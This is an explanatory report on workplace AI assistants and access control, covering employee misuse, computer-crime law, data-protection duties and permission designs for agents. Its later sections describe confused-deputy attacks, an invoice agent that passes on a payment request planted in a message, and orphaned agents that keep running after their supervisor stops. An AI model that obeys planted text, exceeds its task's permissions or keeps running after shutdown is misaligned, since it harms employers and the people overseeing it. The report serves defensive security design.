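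In *Harness-MU* (2026), software determines which users are authorized and tells a planning model, which may not overrule it. For unauthorized users, the plan is to refuse politely and offer help with something harmless. The refusal must not mention who else has access, since even that can reveal information. These limits are instructions in a prompt, so enforcing the software's decision still depends on a model following them.

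## Misuse by employees: logs, discipline and the law

There are few, if any, public, confirmed cases of an employee deliberately using a company assistant to get past an access rule. A limited search of news reports and trade-secret lawsuits found none. Regulators' decisions, incident databases and court files may contain cases that the press missed.

Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed a similar gap on the employer's side. According to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), nobody had shown by September 30, when it was published, that an employer had read what a worker typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. Punishing Omar for asking about a colleague's pay would be such a case. One writer can't rule out dismissals that both the employer and the worker kept quiet.

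The closest public cases involve information leaving a company. Troutman (2026) mentions *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, in which a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and still had access to the material after losing the job. It also cites the Samsung engineers who pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023 to check it for errors. Neither account describes anyone using an assistant to open material that their role did not allow them to see.

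### Why a case could stay hidden

If Omar learns his colleague's salary, the colleague has no way of knowing. In route A, there isn't even a failed attempt to open the file that security staff could investigate.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which litigates trade-secret cases, argues in *Preventing Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* that assistants make theft harder to detect because a conversation can replace the old process of locating, obtaining and removing a secret. An employee can ask for a summary of the pricing strategy without opening a document or moving a file. Software that detects mass downloads would miss this, and a search for copied passages might too, because the answer may look little like its sources.

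The evidence may also be spread across sessions and subjects, so Quinn Emanuel advises investigators to look for a pattern of queries that together reproduce a secret. Someone could learn an unreleased product's price, supplier and launch date by asking three routine questions a week apart.

When misuse is rare, most of the alerts from automatic monitoring can be false. Suppose staff make 100,000 requests, 20 of them improper, and a filter flags 90% of the improper ones and 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,018 alerts, of which 18 would be real. A reviewer would have to read about 57 conversations to find one case of misuse, and many of the other 56 would come from people like Priya, whose jobs involve asking about salaries.

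Even a real alert may have an innocent explanation. Omar could say he came across the figure by accident, like the finance analyst in Petri's example, and his employer would need the wording of his question to show otherwise.

A company that finds misuse has reason to keep quiet because a public account would also reveal its own permission mistakes. European law may require it to tell a regulator, but that isn't a public announcement. A lawsuit may not be worthwhile either. The main US computer-crime law requires a company that sues to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and an employee who reads one salary may cause almost none.

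### What the logs keep

Workplace AI assistants often record more than employees realize. Illingworth points out that, besides keeping the Purview audit log, Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and answers to a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's documentation for business customers describes logs that capture users' prompts and the agent's responses. The company therefore probably has Omar's question in writing for as long as it keeps such records.

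To prove that an employee misused the assistant, an investigator needs the prompt to show what the employee wanted, the answer to show what he received, and the source system's log to show where the information came from. The investigator also needs to know what the employee was supposed to see. If an engineer asked about salaries and the company never wrote down that engineers may not read them, the logs show only that he got an answer from a tool the company gave him.

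When the agent uses Priya's sign-in, an investigator has to match the payroll log to Omar's chat by time. If five people were using the agent in the same minute, the investigator can't tell from the times whose question caused the lookup. The agent could avoid this by sending the requester's name and a conversation number with each command, if the payroll system stores them.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep the records. Troutman's *Cleared for Takeoff?* (2025) warns that opponents in a lawsuit can probably demand to see them, although there are few precedents. It recommends choosing a retention period deliberately rather than accepting Microsoft's long default. A short period leaves fewer records for opponents to demand, but the company could lose the record of Omar's early questions before anyone notices his last one.

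Keeping logs for a long time also puts staff privacy at risk. Illingworth notes that people type health questions, job applications and complaints about their managers into these tools. The UK government consulted until September 30, 2026, on how to regulate workplace monitoring. Its options were a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before deployment, and non-binding guidance.

### A police sergeant's database search

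If a US company caught Omar, prosecutors would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021).

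Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked an acquaintance named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and took it to the local sheriff's office. The FBI set up a test in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his valid credentials, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

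The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision upholding the conviction. Under the statute, people exceed authorized access if they use their access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain", and much of the argument was about the word "so". The government argued that it covered any explicit limit on the circumstances in which people may obtain the information, including the purpose of a search. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, thought it referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer the person may access.

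On Barrett's reading, an employee violates the law by taking information from a folder that is closed to them, but not by taking it from an open folder for a bad reason. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals, because it would cover any employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

The US Supreme Court's docket for the case, *No. 19-783*, shows that the vote was six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, dissented, arguing that people are entitled to information only when they have proper grounds for obtaining it. He compared this to a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Barrett replied that this would be a fair reading of "entitled" on its own, but that it made the word "so" redundant.

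The dissent's view is closer to how companies think about roles. Few employers would accept that Priya's payroll job entitles her to look up her manager's pay out of curiosity. Under the majority's reading, though, she doesn't violate the CFAA, because her situation is almost the same as Van Buren's.

Omar is probably safe from the CFAA in route A too, because his account can open the forgotten spreadsheet and his motive doesn't matter. The one real doubt is that the Court, in a footnote, left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. Suppose a company rule bars engineers from opening payroll files, wherever they find them. That rule restricts which files they may open, whatever their purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that it makes access unauthorized even when the software allows it.

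### When only the assistant can open the file

Route B is unsettled. The case against Omar is that the gate is down for him, because his own account can't open the payroll database, and he got the data anyway by sending his request through an agent. Barrett also rejected a defense Omar might raise. A person who hacks into personnel files can't excuse it by showing that human resources would have handed over paper copies, because what counts is whether the person was entitled to get the information by computer.

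Omar could answer that he did have that right. The company let him use the agent, and the agent gives the figure to anybody who asks. He typed a question into an approved tool and didn't defeat any barrier. He may not have known that the payroll system would have refused him.

Older cases about borrowed sign-ins favor the prosecution. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates had used a current employee's password after their former employer revoked their access. But those associates knew the company had shut them out, and they had the employee's password, whereas Omar never sees Priya's.

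The Ninth Circuit issued its first substantial ruling on AI agents and the CFAA on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith, 2026). Perplexity, an AI startup, makes the Comet browser, which has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, then sued and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit vacated. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help.

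If a court applied the same reasoning to a workplace case, Omar couldn't blame the assistant for the lookup. But the facts differ in ways that could matter. Comet ran on the customer's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. An agent built in Copilot Studio runs in the cloud and could sign in to the payroll system as Priya, so a court would have to decide whether Omar, Priya or the company accessed the system.

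The ruling also doesn't address the question that route B depends on. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court never considered whether Perplexity had authorization, because it had already found that Perplexity didn't access anything. The judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction and limited their decision to the evidence in that case.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asked in comments on the post what this means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might have claims against them. Smith was wary of that result and thought Congress probably didn't want to make such users criminals. Omar would get less sympathy, because Comet's users were shopping in their own accounts, while he was looking at someone else's pay.

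If Omar knew that the company had refused him payroll access, the stronger argument seems to be that the data was off limits to him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because otherwise any badly configured program would count as permission. But courts have to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and no known ruling applies the CFAA to an employee who got data through a workplace agent's wider access.

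### Allison and the Computer Misuse Act

If Omar worked in the UK, he would be at greater risk in route A. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The person doesn't need to have particular data in mind, so a general question about what people at the company earn could be enough.

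Under section 17 of the Act, access is "unauthorised" if the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and doesn't have consent from anyone who is.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this definition in August 1999 to an insider at American Express. The United States wanted to extradite a man named Allison for conspiring with a credit analyst at the company's Florida office. According to SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the analyst was authorized to see the records of customers who owed money. She could also open accounts she had not been told to work on, and she did. She passed on details that her accomplices used to forge credit cards.

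The lower courts thought this wasn't unauthorized access, because she was entitled to see data of the same kind. The Lords disagreed, holding that authority to open one account did not extend to similar ones. She needed permission to see that particular data from someone entitled to give it, and she knew she had none.

The software would have let in both the analyst and Van Buren, but she had committed unauthorized access under UK law, while he hadn't exceeded authorized access under US law. In the UK, Omar therefore can't rely only on his account having been able to open the spreadsheet. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew he wasn't authorized. That would be difficult if somebody in human resources had shared the folder with all staff, because sharing a folder usually looks like consent to open it.

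Route B fits the UK definition more easily. Priya may read salaries, but unless the company has also given her the right to authorize other readers, sharing her agent with Omar doesn't count as valid consent. If she built the agent knowing that he had no right to the data, she could be at legal risk too, because section 1 also covers people who intend to enable someone else's unauthorized access.

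Omar's best argument might come from *DPP v Bignell*, the case that had misled the lower courts. Two police officers had asked computer operators to look up vehicle records for private reasons. Lord Hobhouse, who gave the leading speech in *Allison*, criticized the reasoning in *Bignell* but thought the result was probably right, because the operators had acted within their own authority. Omar's lawyer could compare the assistant to those operators, but the comparison fails if a court treats the assistant as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did, because Omar would then have run the search himself.

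| | US: CFAA after *Van Buren* | UK: Computer Misuse Act after *Allison* |
|---|---|---|
| Omar finds the overshared spreadsheet | Probably no violation | Possible offense if he knew he had no authority |
| Omar uses an agent that signs in as Priya | Unsettled | Probably unauthorized, but untested; he must have known |
| Priya looks up her manager's pay | No violation | Possible offense if her authority covers only the records she needs for her work |

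In the UK, section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offense to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. Prosecutors don't have to show whose account opened the file, though the Act allows several defenses.

### The employer's own duties

An employer can break the law even if Omar doesn't. Under Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must keep the personal data it processes appropriately secure, including against unauthorized processing. Salaries and medical notes are personal data, so the employer has to protect them from colleagues as well as outside hackers.

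Article 32 requires the organization to choose technical and organizational measures that suit the risk, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the nature of the data. It must consider risks such as unauthorized disclosure and access. It must also take steps to ensure that staff with access to personal data process it only on the organization's instructions.

The standard is "appropriate" security, so one misplaced spreadsheet isn't automatically a breach of the law. A company that had audited its permissions and restricted the worst sites before deploying an assistant would be in a fairly good position. A company that knew its payroll folders were open to everyone and switched on Copilot anyway would be much harder to defend. The cost of correcting permissions matters, but so does how easily the assistant can now find the files.

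If an employee uses the assistant to read a colleague's salary without permission, the company may have to report it. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company has to tell the colleague only if the risk is high. It needs logs to judge the risk well, but the logs are also personal data, so it can't keep every conversation forever.

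In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" rule for health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. They must make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, request or disclose to what the purpose requires. They must also identify which groups of their own workers need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions.

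Suppose a hospital's billing clerk asks an assistant why an insurer rejected a claim, and the assistant retrieves the patient's whole chart, including psychiatric notes. The clerk's question may have been proper, but the hospital has probably used more information than the task needed, which HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule restricts. The main exception is for providers requesting information to treat a patient. The rule also doesn't cover the hospital's personnel files, so it wouldn't protect the clerk's salary information.

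HIPAA makes hospitals consider the purpose of access, which the Supreme Court refused to do when it interpreted the CFAA. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to give each user a unique name or number for tracking, and to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Both requirements would be hard to meet if an AI agent used one nurse's login to work for a whole ward.

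### The Chaoyang dismissal

Most employers that caught Omar would probably discipline him rather than call the police. How easily they could discipline him depends on local employment law and on what they had told him beforehand. Most US employers can dismiss staff without proving misconduct, but employers in many other countries have to justify a dismissal.

A court in Beijing's Chaoyang district ruled on the dismissal of a woman surnamed Wu, who did legal and compliance work for an insurance company. According to 央视新闻's *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, in July 2024 she uploaded a table of problems found in company audits to an outside AI platform to get help with data analysis and a slide presentation. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules and withheld her bonuses.

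The company had some reasonable arguments. Wu had signed confidentiality agreements and attended security training, and the company said her legal role gave her a greater duty of care than other staff. It also argued that the platform kept users' data to improve its models, which created a risk of leaks.

Wu won in arbitration and again in court. The company's rules applied only to deliberate leaks, and the court found that she had been trying to do her job more efficiently, using a kind of tool her managers had recommended. No rule specifically banned outside AI tools, and the company had given no training on them. It also failed to prove that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused any loss. The court ordered the company to keep employing her and pay her about 46,000 yuan, and a higher court dismissed the company's appeal.

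The judge, Chai Xu, told *China Youth Daily* for *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (胡, 2026) that the table was a spreadsheet summarizing possible problems in a few words each, and that Wu was entitled to handle the material. Chai said that a platform's general practice of keeping data wasn't enough to establish a serious violation. The court advised employers to list what staff may not upload, write rules for AI use and train people in them, rather than ban everything or assign blame afterward.

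Wu's case is nearly the reverse of Omar's. She put data she was allowed to handle into an outside tool, whereas he would use the company's own tool to get data he wasn't allowed to have. The ruling also rests on Chinese employment law and one company's rules, so it is a weak guide to how a court elsewhere would decide.

The weakness it exposed could still affect Omar's employer. Suppose the company encourages staff to ask the assistant anything, and its confidentiality policy forbids only leaking information to outsiders. Omar could say that he used an approved tool as his managers had suggested and that nothing left the company. He would lose much of that defense if a rule said that finding a file through the assistant doesn't give anyone permission to use it. The rule should also tell staff what to do if they find restricted material by accident, so that the finance analyst can report it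 without fearing for her job.

Omar would have a harder time than Wu showing that he meant well. She could point to the presentation she was preparing, but an engineer has no obvious work reason to ask what a named colleague earns. His prompt would probably be the strongest evidence against him.

Employers still have to treat that evidence fairly. Illingworth describes a UK case in which the telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Teams messages at its Dundee contact centre and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims and received awards of £26,396 and £31,553. The employment judge found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". An employer that has Omar's prompt should ask him why he typed it and check whether the assistant had offered salary figures to other people who never asked for them.

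## Should an assistant be limited to the requester's permissions?

Discipline and prosecution come after Omar has read the salary. A company could try to prevent the disclosure by having its assistant do nothing for him that he couldn't do himself. The argument for this limit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The organization has already decided who may read which data and perform which actions.
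2. Asking through an assistant gives nobody a new reason for access.
3. Therefore, an assistant should do no more for a requester than the requester could do without it.

Some recent research takes roughly the position that an assistant should be limited to the requester's permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent uses its own access to a resource on behalf of a user who isn't permitted to access it. The example is a user who asks for all employees' salaries. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that agents should work only when a user has delegated authority to them, and only with the permissions delegated.

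### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of the payroll database, because the company gave access to payroll staff but not to engineers. It is false of the forgotten salary spreadsheet, which nobody meant to share with everyone. The company may also never have decided whether Omar is allowed to know his team's median salary, since the database's permissions cover records and not statistics calculated from them.

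Someone who opposes the limit could use the first premise too. If the company gave Omar a payroll agent, perhaps it decided that he may have any information the agent gives him. This argument is good if someone with authority over the data made that decision, for example if the person responsible for payroll data approved the agent and knew what it would disclose. It is poor if Priya shared the agent herself, because her job lets her read salaries but not decide who else may read them.

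The second premise is hard to dispute as stated, since Omar's reason for wanting the salary is the same whether he types into a database or a chat window. But an assistant can change how much access he gets, for example by giving him a total instead of a thousand records.

An assistant can also do more damage than a person with the same permissions. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, warns that agents work at a speed and scale far beyond a human's and may use tools or data nobody expected. A company might let Priya open any salary record but not want an agent to read all of them in a minute because it misunderstood her. Agents should therefore have no more permissions than the requester, and many should have fewer.

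Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Companies employ some people to use wider access on behalf of others. If Omar's pay is short, he can phone Priya, who will look up the reason in a system he can't use and tell him. Nobody would call that a bypass, because the company trained Priya to judge what she can tell each caller.

The argument therefore also depends on the premise that an assistant can't make those judgments reliably enough. The experiments described earlier support this for now. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes of payroll staff, whom callers can trick. If models became clearly more reliable than the staff, the case for a strict limit would weaken.

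### Four designs for a payroll agent

Let U be the requester's permissions and A the agent's. Suppose the payroll agent can read the pay calendar and every salary but can't change anything. Omar can read the calendar and his own salary. Priya can read the calendar and every salary, and can also change employees' bank details.

The agent could use its own permissions, A, by signing in to the payroll system as itself. It could use the requester's permissions, U, by signing in as the requester. It could also be limited to the overlap, U ∩ A, so that an action goes ahead only if both the requester and the agent may perform it. The company could add a check of purpose to this third option.

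| | A | U | U ∩ A | U ∩ A and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar asks for a colleague's salary | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Omar asks for his own salary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Priya asks for a salary she needs for a pay run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the check makes a mistake |
| Priya asks for her manager's salary out of curiosity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked, if the check notices |
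| The agent misunderstands Priya and tries to change bank details | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Who appears in the payroll log | Agent | Requester, and the agent if the sign-in names it | Both, if the request names both | Both, plus the purpose |

An assistant acting with A gives Omar the salary. Acting with U prevents this, but when Priya makes a request, it also gives the agent her power to change bank details, even though the agent exists to answer questions. If the log names only her, the company can't easily tell whether she or the agent made a change. NIST warns about this in agents that run under a person's local account, because they can act as that person with all of their access.

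The overlap is the best of the three designs that don't consider purpose. It stops Omar from borrowing the agent's access and stops the agent from using all of Priya's. But it also prevents Priya from having the agent correct bank details when she wants it to. The overlap also achieves little if nobody narrows A, because U ∩ A is just U when the agent's permissions include everything the requester can do.

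### Checking the purpose

Purpose-based access control is older than AI agents. In the basic version, a company labels data with the purposes it may be used for and refuses any other use. An assistant usually has to infer the purpose from the request.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, which narrows the tools the agent is already authorized to use. If Priya asks when payday is, the agent can't use its salary tool to answer, even though both of them have permission. The paper acknowledges that the certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the returned data respects a privacy purpose.

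INTENTCAP, the system in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), uses a language model to draft a temporary set of permissions for each task, based on the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tools' definitions and the agent's environment. It combines these sources by "monotonic narrowing", in which permissions can shrink but not grow. A fixed checker then validates the draft before the agent changes anything. A badly drafted set could still leave the agent with more access than the task needs.

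Neither system would easily catch Priya looking up her manager's pay. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) has a similar difficulty because it compares each interaction with the agent's purpose, which it derives from company policy, the responsibilities of the role and the developer's configuration. This might stop someone from using the payroll agent to draft advertisements, but looking up a salary fits that agent's purpose.

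A company could restrict access further by tying lookups to recorded work. If Priya had to select an open payroll task before the agent fetched a salary, ordinary software could check whether the task concerned the employee whose salary she requested. She could still invent a task, but that would leave a false record with her name on it. Selecting a task would also slow her down dozens of times a day, so the requirement probably makes sense only for executives' pay and similarly sensitive records.

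A check on a request's purpose should only remove permissions, however the company does it. If a model could also add permissions because a request seemed well-meant, its mistakes would let Omar into the payroll database.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a more flexible approach in which the agent's response depends on the user's identity, apparent intent and history. In its example, a junior analyst asks for a financial summary with legitimate intent, but the system concludes that his role doesn't require all the sensitive data. This works well for trimming an answer that fixed permissions already allow, but using it to replace those permissions would be risky because the system is meant for cases where the rules are ambiguous.

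### If existing permissions are too wide

An assistant that copies Omar's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. His old membership of the human resources site is part of U, so an assistant limited to U can use it. *Overlaying Governance* nonetheless recommends basing agents' limits on existing policies instead of recreating those policies for agents. NIST lists "entitlements creep", the gradual build-up of access that people no longer need, among the old problems that agents are likely to make worse.

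The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify letting the assistant exceed the requester's permissions. An assistant with wider access would expose the payroll database as well as the forgotten spreadsheet. The company needs to fix the requester's permissions whichever design it chooses.

If the company wrote a separate set of rules for agents, administrators would have two sets to maintain, even though a fresh start might seem safer. When Omar changed jobs, somebody would have to remove his access under both sets, and the company has already forgotten to remove it once.

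A narrow agent offers some protection in the meantime. If the payroll agent can read only the payroll database, the misplaced spreadsheet is outside A, and the agent can't use it to answer Omar even though he could open it himself. This doesn't help with a general assistant such as Copilot, because its purpose is to search everything the user can open.

### A median salary from records Omar can't read

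Suppose the company wants to let all employees compare their pay with their team's median. Omar can't read his colleagues' salaries, so an agent strictly limited to the permissions it shares with him couldn't read them to calculate the median. That would be a bad result, because the company wants him to have the median, and the median might not reveal anybody's salary.

The company can solve this by treating the median as a resource with its own permission. A small program reads the salaries through its own account and returns only the median. The company then gives Omar permission to use the program. "Read team medians" becomes part of U, so the assistant can make the request for him without exceeding U. A similar program could have given Duffy's colleagues the few ServiceNow details they needed.

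The program still uses authority that Omar lacks, just as Hardy's compiler used authority that its users lacked. But those users could choose which file the compiler wrote to. Omar can choose a team, but he can't choose a record or change the calculation.

A median can still reveal an individual salary if the group is small. Suppose Omar is on a team of three, earns $70,000, and knows that one coworker earns $90,000. If the program reports a median of $82,000, he can work out that the third person earns exactly that, because the median of three salaries is the middle one and neither salary he knows is $82,000. If the median were $90,000, he would learn only that the third person earns at least $90,000.

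The company could refuse to give figures for groups smaller than five, but if the program gave averages, a user could still compare them to work out one person's salary. Suppose five people earn $80,000 on average, and the average rises to $82,000 when a sixth joins. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns 6 × $82,000 − 5 × $80,000 = $92,000. Publishing figures once a year, only for large teams, would make individual salaries much harder to work out.

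Judging the requester's intent doesn't solve the problem. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* proposes that agents distinguish a legitimate request for a summary from an attempt to extract raw data. But on a team of three, even an honest request for a summary can reveal a raw figure.

Permission systems handle aggregated data poorly because they usually judge one request at a time. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) seeks public comment on how a company should determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether users are authorized to see the aggregated response, but it doesn't answer the question.

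### Agents with no live requester

Priya's Friday check for missing bank details runs with nobody present, so blocking maker credentials would stop it. A rule based on the requester's permissions couldn't be applied to the check either, because there is no requester.

The company could treat Priya as the requester because she set up the job. *Overlaying Governance* suggests this answer because it requires a user's delegation. The company would then need to check her current permissions each Friday, not the ones she had when she created the agent. Otherwise, the agent would keep its access to payroll after she moved to another department.

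Alternatively, the agent could have its own narrow account and a named owner. NIST allows for this, since it wants an agent's identity tied to "the user or system operating the agent". Guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners also favors a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges for every agent, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech. A separate account suits work that belongs to a department and should continue when an employee leaves.

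In both cases, somebody has to be able to stop the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent has ended. A company that shut down Priya's main payroll agent might not notice that a helper that agent had started was still reading records.

Even when nobody requests a job, the company can check the permissions of the people who receive its results. The agent emails the list from the Friday check to Priya, for example, so the company can require that every recipient be allowed to see what is in it, as in the proposal to check all participants.

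### Emergencies

Suppose the payroll run fails the night before payday, and nobody in payroll answers the phone. To fix the fault, Omar, the engineer on call, has to see records he isn't normally allowed to open. An assistant limited to his permissions couldn't open them for him.

The company could set up an emergency role in advance. When Omar activated it, the head of payroll would immediately get a notification, and the role would expire after a few hours. Until then, his own permissions would be wider, so the assistant could help him without exceeding them. The record would show that he used the role, and somebody could ask him the next morning why he did.

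The assistant itself shouldn't decide that there is an emergency. It would have to rely on Omar's account, so a false story would be enough to open the payroll database.

The role should be easier to activate when a delay would do more harm. If the only harm is late pay, the company might require a manager's approval even at night. In a hospital, a delay could kill a patient, so it may be better to let any clinician activate the role alone and to review every use afterward. Some clinicians would abuse the role, but the hospital would know who they were.

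### Carrying the requester's identity

To apply U ∩ A, the payroll system needs the identities of both the requester and the agent. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to provide both, called token exchange. It extends OAuth, the widely used method for giving one program limited access to another. A token is a set of information, usually signed, that a program presents to show whom it represents or what it may do.

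Suppose Omar, who has already signed in, asks the payroll agent for his own salary. The agent has a token that identifies him, the *subject token*, and one that identifies itself, the *actor token*. It sends both to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, and requests permission to read a salary from the payroll system. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, then issues a new token.

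| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Omar | The person the agent is acting for |
| act | Payroll agent | The program that is acting |
| aud | Payroll system | Where the token is valid |
| scope | Read salary | What the token permits |
| exp | One minute from now | When the token expires |

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity. They contrast it with impersonation, where the new token names only Omar and the payroll system can't distinguish the agent from him. Delegation is therefore better for a company that wants useful logs, but a request that includes only a subject token can produce only impersonation.

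The token identifies both Omar and the agent, but somebody still has to program the payroll system, or the authorization server, to check both. The scope in the table, "read salary", doesn't specify whose salary. If the payroll system checked only the agent, Omar could get his colleague's salary with a valid token. The standard also doesn't require the authorization server to issue a token that names both parties.

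Short-lived tokens limit the damage if somebody steals one. They also help when the company withdraws Omar's access, because canceling his original token doesn't necessarily cancel the one the agent obtained by exchanging it. A new token that expires after a minute, as in the standard's main example, leaves little time for misuse.

Companies may find that their products record delegation differently. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent method for describing delegation across different kinds of tokens. It proposes one, but it was an independent author's proposal and not an approved standard.

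### Requests that pass through several agents

It is easier to lose track of who made the original request when one agent asks another for help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks for help from a second agent that has it. The second agent may accept the request as a legitimate instruction, because developers generally don't train models to question whether a user has the authority to ask.

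*EAIR* (2026) builds a test around such a handoff. An employee's assistant can search only a public directory, so it has to ask a specialist agent that can read a colleague's full record. The employee asks an innocent planning question and never requests private data. The setup is realistic because it doesn't require the employee to have bad intentions. Among other things, the test varies whether the employee's identity and permissions are passed to the specialist. If the specialist receives only the other agent's request, it has no basis for withholding the private fields from this employee in particular.

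A restriction can also be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices. The agent reads a message with planted text that requests a payment, then passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was read-only. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who called it but can't detect that an earlier agent exceeded its task.

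Token exchange can record the whole chain, but this record doesn't preserve the restriction. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, with earlier actors included for information. In the invoice example, the first agent's name might appear in the finance agent's token, but the payment service would have to ignore it when deciding whether to pay.

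The authorization server therefore has to write the restriction into the scope of each new token. With two agents, the permissions should be U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂, and adding more agents can't make the set larger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, describes credentials that enforce this with cryptography. An agent can tighten a credential's limits before passing it on but can't loosen them. According to the survey, a model may still set the initial limits, and cryptography can't correct them if they are too broad.

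### Human approval for sensitive actions

Some actions should require a person's approval even when U ∩ A allows them, such as changing where somebody's salary goes. The approver needs authority over the action, so Omar shouldn't be able to get into the payroll database by clicking "allow". The payroll system can enforce separation of duties for a pay run only if each request identifies the employee who initiated it.

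NIST warns against relying heavily on such approvals. It compares them to a known attack in which criminals send so many sign-in prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. If an agent constantly asks for permission, employees could likewise start approving everything without reading it. A company should therefore require approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, and use fixed permissions to control the rest.

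The approval should also cover only what the person saw. The survey describes a system called SUDP that ties a user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. If Priya approved one new account number for one employee, the agent couldn't use that approval to change another employee's account.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for linking AI systems to other software, has detailed rules about tokens, but they don't require an assistant to stay within the requester's permissions. In MCP, the assistant's software is a client that connects to servers offering data or tools. The current *Authorization* (2026) specification, dated July 28, makes authorization optional, as did the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of the previous November. The authorization rules are meant for servers that clients reach over the web.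 A server that communicates directly with a program on the same computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's environment.

Web-based servers that do support authorization must reject tokens meant for any other server, and clients must specify which server they want a token for. If the payroll agent reaches the payroll system through an MCP server, that server must not forward the token it received from the agent. It must use a separate token from the payroll system's own authorization server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarded tokens can bypass security controls and leave misleading log entries.

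These rules don't specify whose identity the separate token must carry. A developer could follow all of them and still have the MCP server sign in to the payroll system with one powerful account for everybody. Omar would then get his colleague's salary unless the server checked his permissions itself. The protocol's documentation warns about confused deputies, but mainly about outsiders who trick a server into giving them access without a user's consent.

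The protocol recommends least privilege but does not require it. Clients *should* request only the permissions they need, and authorization servers *should* issue short-lived tokens. If a token is too narrow for an operation, the server should reply with the permissions the operation requires. The client then requests a new token that covers those permissions and all the ones it requested before. This spares users repeated prompts but makes an agent's access tend to grow over a long task.

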